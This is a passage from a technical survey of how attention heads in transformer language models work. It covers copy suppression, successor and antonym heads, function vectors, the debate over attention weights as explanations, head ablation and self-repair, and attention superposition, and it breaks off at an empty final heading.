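Copy suppression also helps explain why GPT-2 small still performs well when researchers remove its name movers. Without them, the model predicts the name less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. This reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

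This head fits the matching and selection parts of the lookup picture unusually well, because it finds an earlier occurrence of one particular word. But anyone who inferred its purpose from its attention pattern would probably conclude that it promotes "love", when it actually suppresses that word.

### From "Monday" to "Tuesday"

Some heads attend to an item in an ordered sequence and write the next one. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested for this with numbers, number words, ordinals such as "first", letters, and the full and abbreviated names of days and months. A head passes the test for "Monday" if attending to it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day. A successor head is one that passes for more than half of the tokens tested. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

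One matrix can do this for several sequences if a token's vector is the sum of a part for its place and a part for its sequence:

$$x_{\text{February}} \approx v_{2} + v_{\text{month}}, \qquad W_{OV}\, x_{\text{February}} \approx W_{OV}\, v_{2} + W_{OV}\, v_{\text{month}}$$

The OV circuit acts on each part separately. It can use "place 2" to raise the scores of third items and "month" to raise the scores of months, so "March" gets both increases. The same effect of "place 2" also helps to produce "third" from "second".

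Gould and colleagues tested this account on Pythia-1.4B by learning to split the vectors into these two parts. When they combined the place of one token with the sequence of another, the result always decoded to the right token on pairs held out from training. This also worked for Roman numerals, which were not in the training data, apart from I, V and X, which are also letters. However, the successor head did not always produce the next item when applied to these recombined vectors, so the split misses something the head uses.

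The model encodes a token's place in a sequence, such as February's place as the second month, partly by its last digit. A sparse autoencoder found ten features, one for each possible last digit, and the feature for 2 was active at "2", "32", "172", "February" and "twelve". A linear probe trained only on numerals gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 other tokens.

They also edited the digits. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head favoured "eighth" over every other ordinal. Such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months when the new digit was larger than the old one. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head generally favours larger numbers and the digit features do not contain this bias. The edits also failed for days and letters, so last digits are only part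 of the mechanism.

In a random sample of ordinary text, succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total improvement to Pythia-1.4B's predictions. The head also had other uses, such as helping to complete acronyms. For example, it could attend to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD".

### Turning "small" into "large"

Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that convert a word's meaning into its opposite. They gave the model a French sentence beginning "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is"), which it completed with "grand" ("big"). An earlier analysis had shown that features for "small" led to features for "large", but not how. Kamath and colleagues traced this step to a small group of heads. Features for "opposite" in the query and for adjectives in the key helped determine where these heads attended.

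When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to answer "grand". It began to predict "petit" itself and French near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the adjective features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

This makes sense if the heads' OV circuits always turn "small" into "large" and the query determines whether the model uses them. Without the request for an opposite, the meaning "small" would still reach the end of the sentence by other routes, but nothing would reverse it. The intervention tests only what controls these heads. The evidence that they perform the reversal comes from tracing features in a single example.

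A linear map can reverse a word's meaning while keeping its topic. Suppose the vector for "small" is $a + s$ and the vector for "large" is $a - s$, where $a$ stands for adjectives of size and $s$ for smallness. A matrix with eigenvalue 1 for $a$ and −1 for $s$ leaves $a$ unchanged and flips the sign of $s$, so it turns each word's vector into the other's.

### Reading functions from the weights

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces MAPS, a method for surveying how common such transformations are without running the model. MAPS uses the matrix $M$ in two ways.

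The first begins with a relation, such as country to capital, and a list $D$ of token pairs that express it. For each pair $(s, t)$, the method checks whether $t$ is among the $k$ tokens whose scores rise most when the head attends to $s$. A head's score for the relation is the share of pairs that pass:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[t \in \text{top}_k(s)\big]$$

For most relations, $k$ was 10, or 25 in models with larger vocabularies. Reversing the signs in $M$ tests for heads that suppress the target instead. Elhelo and Geva covered 20 relations, including copying, first letters, past tenses and translation, in six models (GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama 3.1 models). Between 20% and 36% of the heads they could classify carried out at least one kind of suppression.

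To check the scores, they compared them with what the heads wrote on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.85 for capitals and 0.86 for antonyms, but only 0.45 for matching works to locations. For a word's last letter, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the whole prompt and not just to the word. They also removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation, with these effects on the accuracy of Pythia-12B:

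| Relation | Full model | Without its heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

Removing the heads for capitals did not harm performance on tests of other relations (0.89 before, 0.90 after), so the damage was specific to capitals. These heads depart from the lookup picture in a way that copying heads do not, because "Paris" does not have to appear in the text. The head finds "France" there, and its weights supply the link to the capital.

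MAPS can also start from a head. It picks the 30 tokens whose vectors the OV circuit enlarges most relative to their original length and, for each one, lists the five tokens the head promotes most. It then asks GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. One head mapped units of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of the cases people checked, they agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern.

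MAPS has several limits:

- It leaves out the QK circuit, so it can show what a head would write if it attended to "France", but not when it would do so.
- It can find only operations that pairs of tokens can express, which excludes idioms and anything to do with position.
- It works poorly in early layers, which may not yet represent anything in terms of output tokens.
- A head counts as carrying out a relation if only 15% of the pairs pass. Elhelo and Geva chose this threshold by comparison with random heads, but it means that a head for capitals may fail for most countries.

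### Heads that write a task

Some heads write something that no list of token pairs would capture. Suppose a prompt contains "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" and the model continues with "slow". It has worked out from the examples that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry this information:

1. They ran a model on many prompts for one task and recorded each head's average output at the last token.
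2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed what the task was.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replaced one head's output with its average from the first step, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
4. They repeated this for every head and many tasks, and selected the heads with the largest average effect.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers summed the top ten heads' average outputs for a task to get that task's function vector. They added this vector to the stream about a third of the way through the model, either on shuffled prompts or on prompts with no examples. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten proper examples.

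| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When a prompt gave GPT-J a word followed by "means", adding the vector for opposites raised the share of completions that contained the word's opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

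A retrieved word could not have these effects, because the prompts behind each average used different words and whatever was specific to one word would mostly cancel out. The antonym vector cannot be a fixed step from a word to its opposite either, because adding the same vector cannot turn both "small" into "large" and "large" into "small". Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in later layers, which would also explain why adding it near the end of the model had little effect.

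Function vectors contain some information about words. When researchers converted them into token scores, the highest-scoring tokens were often typical answers for the task, but this information alone was not enough to reproduce a vector's effect.

The heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so they may only collect information that earlier layers have already stored there, such as that "cold" and "small" are opposites of the words before them. These experiments don't rule this out. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that in Qwen3 models, function vectors tended to work only if they were taken from the colon just before an answer. This suggests that the heads assemble a usable summary when it is needed, although the same method had not yet worked in Gemma 3.

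Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found function vectors another way. They predicted each head's output from its average behaviour towards the same kinds of token, then subtracted the prediction from the real output. On prompts with examples, the remainders acted as function vectors. Choosing the heads with the largest remainders worked about as well as testing each head's causal effect, and needed only one run of the model. On such prompts, these heads therefore write something substantially different from what they would usually write for the same tokens.

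### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Researchers had thought that induction heads let models learn a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for both behaviours and took the top 2% for each. In seven models, the two sets had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

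Removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that write function vectors, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to identify the function-vector heads, with ten examples for each task.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did much more harm, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

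The earlier evidence for induction heads used a different measure, the difference between a model's prediction error early in a text and its error later on. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger models, although the gap between the two kinds of head shrank with model size. The two findings are compatible because predicting the 500th token of an article often depends on repeated names and phrases, while completing a list of examples usually requires an answer that has not yet appeared.

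The comparison favors function-vector heads, since Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on similar tasks. Using new tasks reduces this bias but does not remove it. The result is still hard to explain if the models learn tasks mainly by finding and copying earlier tokens.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up writing function vectors had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

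Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models learn the more abstract mechanism. This doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as they develop other functions. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did considerable harm, which is evidence against this second explanation. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would be a better test of the first, but Yin and Steinhardt leave that to future work.

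### Is a transformed lookup still a lookup?

Every head's OV circuit is a fixed linear map. A defender of the lookup picture could accept this and say that a head looks something up and then transforms it, as a database does when it returns a stored price with tax added. But this description would fit any possible head unless the defender also says what the head has to find.

A reasonable requirement for a lookup is that the head's output depends on the content of one or a few positions in a way that could be written as a table. Successor heads come close to meeting it. If the attended word changes from "Monday" to "Friday", the word the head promotes changes from "Tuesday" to "Saturday". Heads for antonyms and capitals also fit, as do copy suppression heads, whose table lists words to avoid.

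Function-vector heads fit the lookup picture much less well. They draw on the answers in several examples, and their average output on prompts with different words can replace their output on a particular prompt. If earlier layers have already labelled each example with its task, these heads may be retrieving the labels, but the earlier layers would then have done the finding and matching that identified the task.

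## What attention weights and ablations can show

The lookup picture's fifth claim is that attention weights show which words a prediction depended on, as they would if heads just returned the content they attend to. The claim is appealing in practice because anyone can colour the words of a text by their weights and read the result as an explanation. Researchers were already disputing such explanations in 2019. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), the dispute helped move the field from looking at attention patterns to removing heads and measuring how much worse the model performs.

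### Different weights, the same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models that were simpler than transformers. A recurrent network read each text word by word in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. They ran three tests:

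1. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word, and how sensitive it was to small changes in the word's vector. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and the sensitivity measure was only about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was about 0.1. The two other measures mostly agreed with each other better than with the weights.
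2. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. In many texts the prediction barely moved, even if one word had originally received a large weight.
3. They searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that were almost as different as two sets can be.

In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the model gave the review a 1% chance of being positive in both cases.

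This can happen because the vector at "was" also contains information from other words. The recurrent network processes the whole review before the attention layer averages the vectors. Suppose the final layer uses one direction of the average, and the vectors at "waste" and "was" both have the value −4 in that direction. Any split of the weight between the two words then gives −4. Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers also mix information between positions in every attention layer.

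One exception was a model that diagnosed diabetes from hospital notes. Shuffling its attention weights changed its positive diagnoses considerably, probably because a few words in the notes were enough to indicate the disease.

### Weights that a model could learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights cannot vary freely, because a trained network computes them from the text. The earlier search had set them directly, separately for each text. The film reviews in the data averaged 179 words, so the search could adjust about 179 weights per review while keeping a single output fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that alternative weights should count as a rival explanation only if a model could learn to produce them.

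They therefore trained a second model, $a$, to imitate the predictions of the original, $b$, while attending differently. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where the first term measures how far apart the two predictions are and the second how far apart the attention weights are. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in attention counts. Since one set of parameters has to work for every text, the second model has much less freedom than the earlier search.

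Such models exist. On film reviews, one scored 0.906 on F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), about the same as the original, while its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. But at any given difference in attention, the predictions changed more than the earlier search had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the first paper had exaggerated how easily the weights can change, though they agreed that the weights were easy to manipulate on most of their datasets.

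Another of their tests checked whether the weights pick out informative words. They trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation and made it combine the words using weights from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences from reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
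| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second model, trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped a network that had never seen the words in context, so they were not arbitrary. The second model's weights usually helped it little, and Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that they are not an equally good explanation.

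The last row also supports the other side. On film reviews, the second model scored 0.905, matching the original, even though its weights were worse guides than equal weights. A trained model can therefore predict accurately while attending mostly to words that carry little information on their own, and a reader who took its weights as an explanation would be misled.

Both papers relied on tasks where attention matters little. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the original type of model to weight all words equally, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but by less than 0.01 on two news-sorting tasks. They dropped those two tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same kind of training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows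 from another, but the training failed to produce different weights. This failed search is weak evidence that these tasks depend more on attending to the right place.

### A large weight on a small value

Even within one head, the attention weight is only part of what a position contributes. By the formula for a head's output, position $j$ adds $a_{ij} W_O v_j$, a vector of length

$$a_{ij}\,\|W_O v_j\|$$

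Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product instead of the weight alone. Take an invented head that attends to three tokens, one of which is a separator that marks the end of a passage:

| Attended token | Weight | Length of $W_O v_j$ | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 14% |
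| "not" | 0.15 | 6 | 0.90 | 81% |
| "the" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |

A picture of the weights would suggest that the head mostly uses the separator, but most of what it writes comes from "not".

Kobayashi and colleagues found the same discrepancy in BERT, a transformer from 2018 in which every position can attend to every other. Separators, full stops and commas received large weights but contributed little. At separators, the correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed value was −0.69, so the two factors tended to cancel. For ordinary words, the correlation was almost zero (−0.06).

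Common words also had less influence in BERT, though the attention weights did not show this. Rarer words had longer transformed value vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight (0.06).

The product is a better measure than the weight, but it does not account for direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel, and a long contribution has no effect if later layers do not use its direction.

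A position with a small product can also be important. If we removed the separator from the invented example, softmax would divide its weight between the other two tokens in proportion to their existing weights. The weight on "not" would rise from 0.15 to 0.75, and its product from 0.90 to 4.5. The separator adds almost nothing to the head's output but keeps that output small by taking weight from the other tokens, as attention sinks do in many language models.

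### How many heads a model can lose

Removing whole heads avoids having to interpret their weights. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) started from trained translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. They multiplied each head's output by a gate that could close completely, added a penalty for open gates, and continued training the encoder.

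In translation from English to Russian, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15 points. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and the full models scored about 30. On film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered the score by 0.25 points. The last heads removed were those with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. The original results show that heads for neighbouring words were among the most important, although Kadem and Zheng report that this study found them among the least important.

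Voita and colleagues also compared each head's importance with how concentrated its attention was. Heads that usually put most of their weight on one token tended to be important. The clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which spread its attention more widely and attended most to the rarest words in the sentence. A head can therefore still be important when its attention is spread over many tokens.

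In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig ran a stricter test of how many heads a model can lose, with no further training. They masked heads in a large English–French translation model and in BERT. Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, only 8 changed its BLEU score significantly when removed alone, and for half of those the score went up.

These small effects do not mean that one can remove all the other heads together. To choose an order of removal, Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a number $\xi_h$, normally 1, and measured how sensitive the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ was to it:

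$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

When the least sensitive heads were removed first, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance fell sharply. Some layers tolerated much less removal. Keeping only the best head in the last layer of attention from the output sentence to the source sentence lowered the translation model's score by more than 13 BLEU points.

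Further training probably explains much of the gap between the two papers. The English–French model's score fell from 36 to around 30 when only a fifth of its encoder heads were left, whereas the English–Russian model kept a similar share and lost almost nothing. The comparison is rough because the models and languages differ. But Voita and colleagues saw the remaining heads change during pruning, and some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too. Their result shows that a model can learn to translate with few heads, but it doesn't show that the original model was using only those few.

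These models are small and old, and an average score can hide a head that matters a great deal for one task. In newer language models, masking about 5% of heads can destroy retrieval from long texts if they are the retrieval heads. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to find the heads in Qwen3-1.7B that matter most for retrieval. They kept softmax attention in those heads, replaced it with linear attention in the others, and retrained the model on 15 billion tokens. With softmax attention in one head out of eight, the model did as well on long texts as a design that kept it in one layer out of four. The result suggests that most heads can work without softmax's sharp selection, at least after retraining, but not that they do nothing, since the replaced heads still move information between positions.

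### Training with random attention

Researchers can also intervene before training, by preventing a model from learning where to attend. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small transformers under two separate restrictions of this kind. In the first, the query and key matrices kept their random starting values, so attention still depended on the text but the model could not adjust the matching directly. In the second, a fixed random table set how much each position took from every other position, regardless of the text. Unlike attention weights, the table's entries could be negative. All other parameters were trained.

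| Task | Ordinary transformer | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the value paired with a key, from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Follow several induction steps in a row | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Check whether parentheses balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Judge whether a review is positive | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

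The fixed table fails at retrieval because the right key can be anywhere, while the table's weights are the same for every text. It succeeds at addition because the digits that belong together are always in the same places. Its success on reviews suggests that sentiment depends more on the words as a collection than on finding any particular one. Sentiment, one of the main tasks used in the dispute about explanation, may therefore be a poor place to look for evidence that attention weights matter.

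Models with frozen queries and keys did surprisingly well. In one example, Dong and colleagues found that such a model had formed an induction head. This is possible because an attention score depends on the residual stream as well as on the query and key matrices. Suppose the random matrix $W = W_Q^T W_K$ happens to give a high score when the query token's residual stream points along $u$ and the key token's points along $w$. Parts of the model outside the head can then learn to write "the current token is A" along $u$ and "preceded by A" along $w$, and to use other pairs of directions for other tokens.

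On language modelling, the frozen version came close on a dataset of educational web pages, with a log perplexity of 3.16 compared with 3.05. On Wikipedia text the figures were 3.07 and 2.78, so its perplexity was about a third higher if the logarithms are natural. The paper calls the frozen version "competitive", which is generous for the Wikipedia result. The fixed table was much worse on both datasets, at 4.08 and 3.73.

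Freezing the MLPs left retrieval at 100% but greatly reduced memorisation of random pairs. In a test with about 260,000 pairs, the model with frozen MLPs recalled 19%, compared with 69% for the model with frozen queries and keys and 100% for an ordinary transformer. The frozen-MLP model also had only about half as many trainable parameters, which explains part of its lower recall.

These experiments identify what a model needs in order to learn a task, but they cannot show how an ordinary trained model performs it. That model may use a learned attention pattern even where a random one would have been enough.

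### When later heads hide the damage

Removing a head may have little effect either because the head contributed little or because other components changed in response and replaced its contribution. Researchers call this replacement self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied it in language models. Earlier work had already found an example in GPT-2 small, where backup heads compensate when the name mover heads are removed.

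One can measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with the drop in that score when the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score by writing directly to the output, and it has no other route to that score. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the score by 2. If the score falls by only 0.8, later components have made up the other 1.2, and the ablation has understated the head's normal contribution by 60%.

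This can happen without any part of the model detecting the damage. A backup head may attend to a name only because an earlier head has not yet written that name into the stream. Copy suppression has a similar effect, because a weaker prediction leaves less to suppress. The rescaling step before the output can also compensate. If removing a head shortens the stream's final vector from 10 to 9, rescaling enlarges everything that remains by about 11%.

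Self-repair seems to occur in larger models too. Kamath and colleagues could stop the "Aunt Sally" induction in Claude Haiku 3.5 by altering far fewer heads when they froze the attention patterns of the rest. Self-repair would explain this, but they offer it only as a hypothesis and leave a closer study for later. Freezing the patterns does not block repair through changed values or MLPs.

Self-repair makes it risky to rank heads by removing them one at a time. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect, so both look unimportant even though removing both has a large effect.

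Ablation can also overstate what a head does. Suppose a head adds almost the same vector, (5, 0), at every position in every text, and later layers have adapted to it. Setting the head's output to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and its predictions may collapse. The head could then seem to supply vital information about the text, although it supplies almost none. Mean ablation avoids this error by replacing the output with its average over many texts, which leaves the constant in place. A large effect from mean ablation is therefore better evidence that the model depended on something specific from the head, but only for the kind of text tested. The head can behave differently on a wider range of texts, although Michel and colleagues found a correlation above 0.5 between the effects of removing a head on two different test sets.

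### From where a head attends to what it carries

Attention weights are still an easy source of hypotheses. But the weights of the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends to foreign cities gave a misleading first impression, which only further tests corrected. Removing that head could have shown whether the model needed it for a given sentence, but not which features of a token made the head attend to it.

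Activation patching can identify what information a component carries if it compares two prompts that differ in the right way. Suppose one prompt says that the jam is in box B and the other says box C. If copying a head's output from the second run into the first changes the answer from B to C, the output carries information about which box. That information might be the letter, the box's place in the list or a pointer to either, and distinguishing these requires further pairs of prompts. The test cannot detect information that is the same in both prompts.

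The direction of copying matters as well. Call a prompt that leads to the correct answer the clean one, and a version altered to lose that answer the corrupted one. Suppose two heads are involved in producing the answer:

| Intervention | If either head is enough | If both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Put one head's corrupted output into the clean run | Answer survives | Answer is lost |
| Put one head's clean output into the corrupted run | Answer returns | Answer stays lost |

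Running only the first test would miss both heads in the middle column, and running only the second would miss both in the right-hand column. The experiments on stories about what characters can see included a case of the second kind, because in some layers the researchers had to copy both the address and the pointer.

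## Whether a single head is the right unit of explanation

When removing a head makes a model worse at one task, researchers usually name the head after that task. The name implies that the head has a single function, as does the lookup picture's fourth claim, that each head does one kind of lookup. The name can mislead because the head may do unrelated work on other texts, or may do only part of a job it shares with other heads.

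### One head with three behaviours

Luger and colleagues re-examined an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that measures the width of finished lines. On ordinary text, they saw this head do three things:

- At a newline, it attends to the previous newline. This is the behaviour that earlier work had studied.
- At the end of a year, it attends to the beginning. The tokeniser splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
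- In a long word that the tokeniser has split, it attends from one piece to an earlier piece, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

Tokens that look different to a person can still produce similar queries and keys, so the head might be doing the same thing in all three behaviours. To check this, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote most. They then ran a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

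Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect the attention score. As a stronger test, they propose building three heads that each do one of these jobs and checking that together they reproduce the original head's output. They have not run this test. Still, the clusters agree with the attention patterns, and the researchers could assign all but a few examples to one of the three behaviours.

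Even the behaviour with years has an unexplained limit. QK attribution paired a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. But when the researchers tried one year after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The tokeniser splits 1986 and 1987 the same way, and the researchers had seen no sign of a cut-off in the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

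### A head with a broader job than its name suggests

The answer-selection head in the same model is named for what it does on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the option the model has marked as correct. None of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. This is unsurprising, since multiple-choice questions are rare in ordinary text and a model is unlikely to have a whole head just for them.

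PCA did not help here because the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues therefore broke down the head's attention scores on a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the OV circuit copied the content at the attended token, much as an induction head does. The QK circuit matched a key feature for content that the model had marked as relevant with a query feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content.

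The individual features were different in each case, however. For example, the query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could have one general behaviour, or many separate behaviours that follow the same template. To investigate this, the researchers multiplied the directions of two key-side features, $u_g$ and $u_{g'}$, by the head's key matrix and compared the results:

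$$\cos\big(W_K u_g,\; W_K u_{g'}\big)$$

A key matrix can make unrelated features look alike. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but a matrix that keeps only the first entry turns both into 1. Similarly, in the answer-selection head, the features that ended up closest to "correct answer" were other signs of relevant content, although they were almost perpendicular to it in the residual stream. In the same analysis of a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

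Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, general behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples and cannot yet describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it on every text. The overlap between keys could also save space without reflecting one general rule, because a head loses nothing by giving the same key to two features that never occur in the same text.

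### Doing several jobs without superposition

Neurons in an MLP also often respond to unrelated things. A neuron writes along one fixed direction, and its activation only determines how much it writes. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on both Korean text and academic citations, it adds the same vector in both cases, so a later layer needs information from other neurons to tell them apart. In this arrangement, called superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving each feature a combination of them.

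A head has more room. Take an invented OV circuit of rank 2:

$$W_O W_V = w_1 r_1^T + w_2 r_2^T$$

If the token "1" has a component along $r_1$ but none along $r_2$, and newlines have the reverse, the head writes along $w_1$ when it attends to "1" and along $w_2$ when it attends to a newline. A later layer that reads only $w_1$ receives information about years but not line widths, and no other head is needed to separate the two. A head with 64-entry values can write in up to 64 independent directions, so it can do several jobs and keep their outputs separate.

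The jobs still share one softmax, so if the query at some token matched both a "1" and a newline, more attention weight on one would leave less for the other. That rarely matters for the line-width head, because a token cannot be both a newline and the end of a year.

Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore be polysemantic (have several unrelated behaviours) with or without superposition. They have not determined which is true of the line-width head.

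### One behaviour spread over several heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that models spread a single attention behaviour over several heads, so that no one head shows it alone. Suppose two heads both carry information about whether a noun is plural, but one adds it to the residual stream and the other subtracts it. The first token of the text contains no such information.

| Attended token | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Head 1 minus head 2 |
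|---|---|---|---|
| "cats" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "dogs" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First token | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The contributions from "cats" cancel and the first token contributes nothing, so together the heads carry information only from "dogs". Neither head's attention pattern would show this.

In a 2025 update on research at Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for this kind of sharing with multi-token transcoders. A multi-token transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce an attention layer's output using a large set of features:

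1. An encoder measures how active each feature is at every position, as in a sparse autoencoder. Call this $z_f(j)$ for feature $f$ at position $j$.
2. Each feature has a learned number $c_{fh}$ for every head $h$ in the layer. These numbers combine the heads' attention patterns into one pattern for the feature, which moves its activations to later positions.
3. A decoder multiplies each moved activation by the feature's output direction $d_f$ and adds up the results.

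Leaving out constant terms, the prediction for the layer's output at position $i$ is

$$\hat h_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h c_{fh}\, a^{h}_{ij}\Big)\, z_f(j)$$

In the invented example, a feature for plural nouns could have the numbers 1 and −1 for the two heads, which would produce the last column of the table.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads. Many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. A single head's attention pattern cannot do this because softmax weights are never negative.

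For comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, this version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features, and its features linked apparently unrelated tokens more often. They call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and ask readers to treat all their results as preliminary.

Redundancy could explain part of the gap. If two induction heads copy the same surname, an unrestricted feature can use both, while the restricted version needs a separate feature for each. This would double the number of active features even if each head were easy to understand on its own.

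The same update reports evidence of sharing between layers. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors from layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. One autoencoder trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones for the same error. But much of the information in the residual stream at layer 4 may still be there at layer 10, so values in both layers can represent the same information. A joint autoencoder would then need fewer active features even if the heads in the two layers used that information for different purposes.

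### Why there is still no confirmed example

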